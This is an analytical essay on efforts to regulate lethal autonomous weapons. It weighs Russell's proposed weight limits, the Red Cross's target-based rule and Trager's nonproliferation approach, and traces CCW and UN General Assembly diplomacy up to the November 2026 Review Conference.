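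This is almost certainly *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019), a roadmap published that October, since the newsletter links to a copy on the website of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, one of its seven authors. Russell and Scharre were also authors, less than two years after their public argument over *Slaughterbots*. Russell thus put his name to a claim in the introduction that opponents of a ban often make, that AI could improve compliance with the laws of war and reduce harm to civilians.

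In his essay, Russell recalls a different idea from the meeting, which was to require autonomous weapons to exceed a minimum weight and carry a minimum amount of explosive. This would rule out small anti-personnel weapons. The idea is modelled on the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868. In 1863 the Russian military had developed a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, mainly for blowing up ammunition wagons. According to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, the Russians modified it in 1867 to explode on contact with soft substances as well, which made it a terrible weapon against people. Russia then called a conference, which banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Russell says the ban still holds "at least approximately". He is right to qualify it, because armies have used exploding bullets against aircraft since the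 First World War.

Russell thinks a similar limit could eliminate swarms as weapons of mass destruction. The major powers could keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, so they would not have to fear a rival surprising them with one.

If each of the million weapons in Russell's scenario had to carry at least 400 grams of explosive, they would need about 400 tonnes of it instead of three, as well as much larger aircraft. A massacre would still be possible, but it would be more expensive, and preparations for it would be easier to notice. However, this minimum would leave the Kargu-2 legal, since its charge weighs about 1,360 grams.

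Russell considers such an agreement better than nothing but far from ideal. It would in effect concede that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers would keep pushing for smaller and cheaper weapons, and a black market would probably develop.

His comparison with 1868 also hides a difficulty. The 400-gram limit was the weight of the smallest artillery shell of the time, so it followed an existing gap between bullets and shells. Drones come in every size, so any minimum would be more arbitrary. An inspector could weigh a drone, but would still have to find out whether it was autonomous. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states could avoid this problem by banning all small armed drones, whether or not a human flies them. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. A ban on all small armed drones would be much easier to verify,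 but it would mean asking armies to give up what has become one of their most useful weapons since the war in Ukraine.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which Russell's essay lists among the supporters of a ban, would decide which weapons to ban by their target instead of their size. In August 2026 Laurent Gisel, who heads its arms unit, stressed that the organisation does not want to prohibit all autonomous weapons. *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026) reports that it wants to ban those whose effects the operator cannot adequately predict and those that target people directly. It would restrict the rest.

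The Red Cross's rule would meet Russell's main objection to a size limit, because it would ban machines designed to target people, whatever their size. Armies could still build autonomous weapons to attack ships or tanks. But a drone that looks for trucks may differ from one that looks for people only in its software, so the rule would be harder to verify than a minimum weight.

### Trager's case for nonproliferation

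Robert Trager, a political scientist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed another approach in his reply to Russell in Issues in Science and Technology. He would first try to stop advanced autonomous weapons from spreading, and only then build norms against using them. He thinks the meetings in Geneva may have helped create a moral sanction, but one that would lose its force once rival states all had effective versions of the weapons.

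Trager reads the biological weapons precedent differently from Russell. He argues that major powers generally do not give up an important military technology unless they have a substitute. They were willing to sign the Biological Weapons Convention because they had nuclear weapons, which they considered more effective for the same purposes. This also explains why the Soviet Union's violation of the treaty, through a large secret programme, mattered relatively little to other countries' security. Autonomous weapons will probably do things that no other weapon can, so Trager expects the major powers to keep them. Smaller countries will do the same if they fear that their rivals will not disarm.

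The two accounts of 1969 are compatible, because Russell explains why Nixon wanted biological weapons to disappear and Trager explains why he could give them up first. Trager's point is a strong objection to a total ban on autonomous weapons, because nothing obvious would replace an autonomous submarine or an aircraft that keeps fighting when the enemy jams its radio link. It is a weaker objection to a ban on swarms designed for mass killing, because the nuclear powers already have a means of mass destruction and have no more need of a cheap one than Nixon did. But small autonomous drones would also be useful against soldiers, and nuclear weapons are no substitute for them in that role.

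A different weakness of Trager's own proposal is that the technology may be too easy to copy. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Need to be Regulated*, from GovAI, the research centre where he worked, describes what a nonproliferation agreement might contain. States would require safeguards against copying software, decide which kinds of software should not be public, restrict transfers of sophisticated hardware, and make it a crime to finance the spread of the weapons. But according to the proposal itself, nobody could prevent the independent development of basic systems.

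Scharre and Lamberth are sceptical of attempts to "bottle up" AI because so many civilian products use it. The article in Communications of the ACM says more bluntly that nobody can effectively stop armed groups from getting the weapons, which they could assemble from civilian parts. But there is a partial precedent for controlling such technology in the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that has restricted exports of technology for making chemical and biological weapons since 1985. A similar arrangement would probably do little to stop a single crude drone, but it might delay the spread of software that lets thousands of drones coordinate.

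Nonproliferation would also let the countries that already have the weapons keep them. Trager acknowledges that other countries would need security guarantees in return for giving up a means of defence. He sees his approach as compatible with moral norms, since the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons developed alongside the system that limits their spread. But many developing countries already worry that stronger states will use autonomous weapons to impose their will, and they may not welcome an agreement that makes this imbalance permanent.

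### Strong states and partial limits

Much of the disagreement is about whether strong states would gain or lose from a ban. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) judged that the effect of any treaty would depend mainly on whether the United States took part and persuaded other military powers to follow.

Self-interest may not be enough to make a ban hold, as the history of the crossbow suggests. Popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and again in 1139. Scharre and Lamberth think the most plausible motive was that the weapon allowed a barely trained commoner to kill an armoured knight, which is similar to Russell's fear about what cheap weapons could do to powerful states. Medieval rulers still hurried to add crossbowmen to their armies because none of them wanted to be the only one without crossbows, even though they might all have been safer if nobody had them.

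Japan's rulers, on the other hand, largely gave up firearms for about 250 years after Tokugawa Ieyasu had ended the country's feudal wars. By then the government could move all the gunsmiths to one city and approve almost none of their orders. Nixon's position was somewhere in between, since he had a dangerous rival but also a nuclear deterrent. Russell's argument therefore has to show both that everyone would be safer without autonomous weapons and that a country could survive someone else's cheating. The second claim is easier to believe for swarms than for submarines.

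Even a ban that suited strong states might not protect everyone. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of retaliation restrains armies more than legal obligation does. Nazi Germany used poison gas extensively, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas, and Bashar al-Assad used it on his own people in Syria. An ethnic minority threatened by its own government's drones could not retaliate either. A ban would help such people mainly by preventing the weapons from being produced.

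The other disagreement is about whether a partial limit would last. Scharre and Lamberth's evidence is mixed. Other states can check a weight limit, but when a technology is new, rules about a weapon's purpose tend to last longer than rules about technical details. In 1899 governments banned projectiles filled with gas but forgot about canisters, and Germany exploited the loophole in the First World War. That favours the Red Cross's rule over a minimum weight, if states can find a way to verify the rule.

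Governments are divided over whether to seek a modest agreement. Blanchard writes that some officials fear it would rule out a stronger one later, while others see even a nonbinding declaration as a step towards one. Russell seems to see merit in both views. He would prefer a limit on small weapons to no agreement, but he expects it to come under constant pressure once it is signed.

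## Why there is still no treaty

CCW member states could adopt a ban or a partial limit as a new protocol, but only if none of them objects. Russell named the United States and Russia as the main objectors in 2022, with some support from Britain, Israel and Australia. Thirty countries had declared support for a ban. The American government had proposed a "non-binding code of conduct" instead.

### The failed round of 2021 and the veto

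CCW members hold a review conference every five years. Before the one in December 2021, the Red Cross and several campaign groups pressed governments to start work on a treaty. According to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021), governments agreed only to keep talking. Amnesty International UK blamed Russia and the United States, which were both investing heavily in autonomous weapons. In her reply to Russell in Issues in Science and Technology, Angela Kane says 23 states warned that the CCW would remain a "viable forum" only if its talks produced a result that matched the urgency of the problem. The 2022 schedule had ten days of meetings, and she doubted anyone would heed the warning.

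Kane attributes part of the problem to a change in 2016, when the talks moved to a Group of Governmental Experts. The group can adopt reports only by consensus, which gives "a veto power to every participating state". The change probably mattered less than she suggests, because any CCW member could already veto a treaty.

The veto shapes the talks long before any final decision, because governments that want a treaty have to keep offering weaker wording until the least willing state accepts it. A government that prefers the status quo can just wait. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, notes that CCW members last adopted a new protocol in 2003. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

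Governments also distrust one another, and Russell suggested a partial remedy to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). A treaty could require a physical gap between a human-piloted drone's onboard computer and its firing circuit, so that nobody could make the drone autonomous just by changing its software. Inspectors could also check that a country had enough piloting stations for its drones. The gap would work well for a drone that drops grenades, but it seems less likely to stop one that explodes on impact, because software that can steer such a drone into a person may not need to fire anything.

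### Britain's definition

Russell told the same committee that he had always found Britain a good-faith participant, but that its policy puzzled him. In 2013 Lord Astor said for the government that the Ministry of Defence had "no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention". In Geneva in 2021, British diplomats said they opposed weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", and that using them could not satisfy humanitarian law. Yet Britain opposed a treaty against the weapons it had renounced. Russell said that if autonomous weapons could decide a war, this was a policy of "military suicide", because Britain was insisting that its enemies be allowed to have them.

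Britain reserved the word "autonomous" for machines "capable of accepting higher-level intent", and called a weapon "automated" if it followed an identifiable set of rules. Under this definition, most of what other countries call autonomous weapons would be merely automated. When AI researchers asked for a ban in 2016, the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, replied that it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define". Russell objects that negotiators can narrow a broad definition by adding conditions, but can do nothing with one that no weapon meets.

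This explains the pledge better than it explains the opposition to a treaty. Russell himself mentioned a simpler reason for the opposition, which is that Britain thinks existing law already prohibits any weapon that cannot comply with it. Later events also suggest that the definition was not the main obstacle. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that Britain favoured the broader wording in a 2025 dispute. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the text to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. Britain and most other states argued that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" might narrow the group's work too much. But Britain was not among the 42 CCW members that declared that September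 that they were ready to move towards negotiations.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Russell predicted that the diplomacy would "inevitably" move to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can outvote objectors. His precedent was the nuclear test ban treaty, which the Assembly adopted in 1996 after it had stalled in the Conference on Disarmament, another body that works by consensus. However, diplomats had already written that treaty in the Conference, so the Assembly only had to vote on it. The vote also could not make any government join the treaty, which has never entered into force because the United States and several other countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

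Austria and a varied group of co-sponsors put forward resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the General Assembly adopted all three. The 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, which 96 states attended. Bruun and colleagues write that many delegates welcomed the chance to discuss matters that the Geneva talks mostly leave out, such as police use of the weapons and their spread to armed groups. Talks in New York are also more inclusive, since every UN member has a mission there. Most states still preferred the CCW and saw the consultations as a supplement to it.

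Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Geneva experts, told the New York meeting that his group had until the end of 2026 but was supposed to finish before the end of 2025 if it could (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The group needed until September 2026.

On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted its third resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and China abstained. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution, and Israel had abstained. Bruun and colleagues think the change of US administration, geopolitical tension and objections to the text probably all contributed to the shift. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that President Trump vows in his 2025 National Security Strategy that America will dominate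 autonomous weapons. The US government evidently disagrees with Russell about where its self-interest lies.

The Assembly's disarmament committee voted again on 29 October 2026, when 163 countries called on CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", with five against and nine abstentions. All of the previous year's opponents except Burundi voted against it again.

Support for a treaty was weaker than these majorities suggest, because an "instrument" can be a voluntary code as well as a binding protocol. At the conference three weeks later, only about 100 countries backed binding rules. This does not mean that support for a ban had tripled from Russell's figure of 30, because a government can want binding rules that prohibit some autonomous weapons and only restrict others.

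Russell was half right about the UN General Assembly. The discussion spread there, but states used their votes to call for negotiations in Geneva. Bruun and colleagues believe governments were holding back in other forums until the Geneva experts had finished. If so, the Geneva talks, which could not produce a treaty, also discouraged governments from starting one elsewhere.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

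According to a United Nations document (2025), the experts had worked since 2024 under instructions to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". They could therefore discuss what rules should contain without settling whether the rules would bind anyone. Most states came to accept the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagreed about its legal force. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross thought humanitarian law already required such control. The United States considered it useful guidance for complying with the law, but not a requirement.

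The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and In den Bosch presented it to the conference's preparatory committee as the end of "an intensive three-year period of work", according to a United Nations transcript. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls the report "heavily watered-down". The characterization of the weapons that the group adopted that day partly supports this. It includes identification, as India, Japan and Singapore had wanted, and it refers to loss of life, although most states had wanted to drop the word "lethal" so that the rules would also cover weapons that only injure people or damage objects.

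In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. The American and Russian governments had made clear that they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

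The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over procedure. It concerned the rights of observers, including the campaigners, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russell had already complained to the Lords in 2023 that Russia was refusing to let civil society groups speak. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, says Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

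Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted the states that supported a treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters put the number at around 100 and named the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

Løvold gives the most detailed account of what happened next, though some of it comes from hallway talk. By Thursday evening, the main parts of Schialer's proposal were all in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed on. Somebody had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the words of the old mandate. On Friday afternoon, a new draft mentioned a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what that meant, since the CCW is itself a framework for protocols.

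During the night the supporters of a treaty gave up one term after another. The protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still had the word "negotiate" and described an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both. Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The conference ended after four o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November.

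| Text | What states would do | Intended result | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' mandate for 2024–26 | consider and formulate | elements of an instrument | 2026 |
| Proposal by seven countries | negotiate | draft protocol | 2027 |
| Schialer's proposal | negotiate | draft protocol | 2028 |
| Decision of 21 November 2026 | elaborate | an instrument, legal status undecided | 2028 |

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in his title, but he describes only Russia objecting to the last few words. Reuters also says Russian opposition weakened the outcome. Because one objection is enough to block agreement, the American delegation never had to show whether it would have accepted "negotiate" by itself. Its vote in New York three weeks earlier suggests it would not have.

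### How far the decision goes

The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the 128 member states had agreed to start drafting an instrument. He told reporters that diplomacy could "still deliver concrete results" even in a divided world. Izumi Nakamitsu, who now holds Kane's old post as UN disarmament chief, also spoke of a "significant achievement". But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that she acknowledged the outcome could be seen as "glass half full or half empty", because Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year.

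Campaigners were far less happy. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark called the result an "empty agreement" and blamed the consensus principle. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

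The diplomat's verdict seems about right. The old mandate only required states to produce elements of an instrument, and now they are supposed to write the instrument itself. A mandate to "elaborate" can still produce a treaty. In 2019 Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the finished convention in 2024. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention. In Geneva, losing the word "protocol" probably matters more than losing "negotiate", because any member can now accept a text in 2028 and still refuse to make it binding.

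### Pressure from the public and from scientists

Kane had put her hope in public pressure. By 2026 Guterres, Pope Leo XIV and the Red Cross were all calling for binding rules. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons. The institute campaigns for such a treaty, and people can easily agree to "control" without specifying what it would forbid. Still, public opinion has been on the campaigners' side for years, and the American position has hardened.

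Russell put more hope in professional societies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and the Association for Computing Machinery. The societies have no vote in Geneva, but they could influence researchers more directly. Russell told the Lords that the most talented AI researchers refuse to work on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and that civilian companies pay them far better than the defence industry does. He thought this was one reason autonomous weapons had progressed slowly. A professional rule against such work could strengthen that reluctance without any government's consent. Russell acknowledged the usual reply, that China does not have this problem, and said Western countries would have to face the question if an arms race began.

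### A treaty without the objectors

Russell also thought a treaty might come about outside the UN, as the ban on anti-personnel landmines did. Six nongovernmental organisations started the movement for that ban in the early 1990s, and governments concluded the treaty in 1997. A convention on cluster munitions came about in a similar way in 2008.

Campaigners were already considering this after the failure of 2021, which some of them told Fortune (2021) might be the best opportunity in years. The idea came up again as soon as the 2026 conference ended. Tegmark urged frustrated governments to "take the issue elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard", which sounds more like the General Assembly than the landmine route. Løvold also wants them to go elsewhere but doesn't say where. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials think states should be prepared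 to consider a process outside the present UN framework, but it names no government that has proposed one. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* reports that regional groups from Latin America to Africa have issued joint calls for regulation, and these groups may be a starting point.

Governments that left the CCW could write stronger rules, because Russia and the United States would have no veto over them. But neither country would be likely to join, just as neither has joined the landmine treaty. That treaty has also become a less encouraging model since Russell wrote, because several countries have withdrawn from it, according to Swissinfo.

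A treaty might still hinder the mass production that worries Russell most. He reminded the Lords that before the landmine treaty, manufacturers made mines in huge numbers and sold them on international arms markets. A treaty among 100 countries could keep small autonomous weapons out of those countries' factories and markets. It would not cover factories in the United States or Russia, and perhaps not those in China or in Turkey, where STM makes the Kargu-2, since China and Turkey abstained in the Assembly's 2025 vote. Governments that held back while the Geneva experts worked now have a new reason to wait until 2028.
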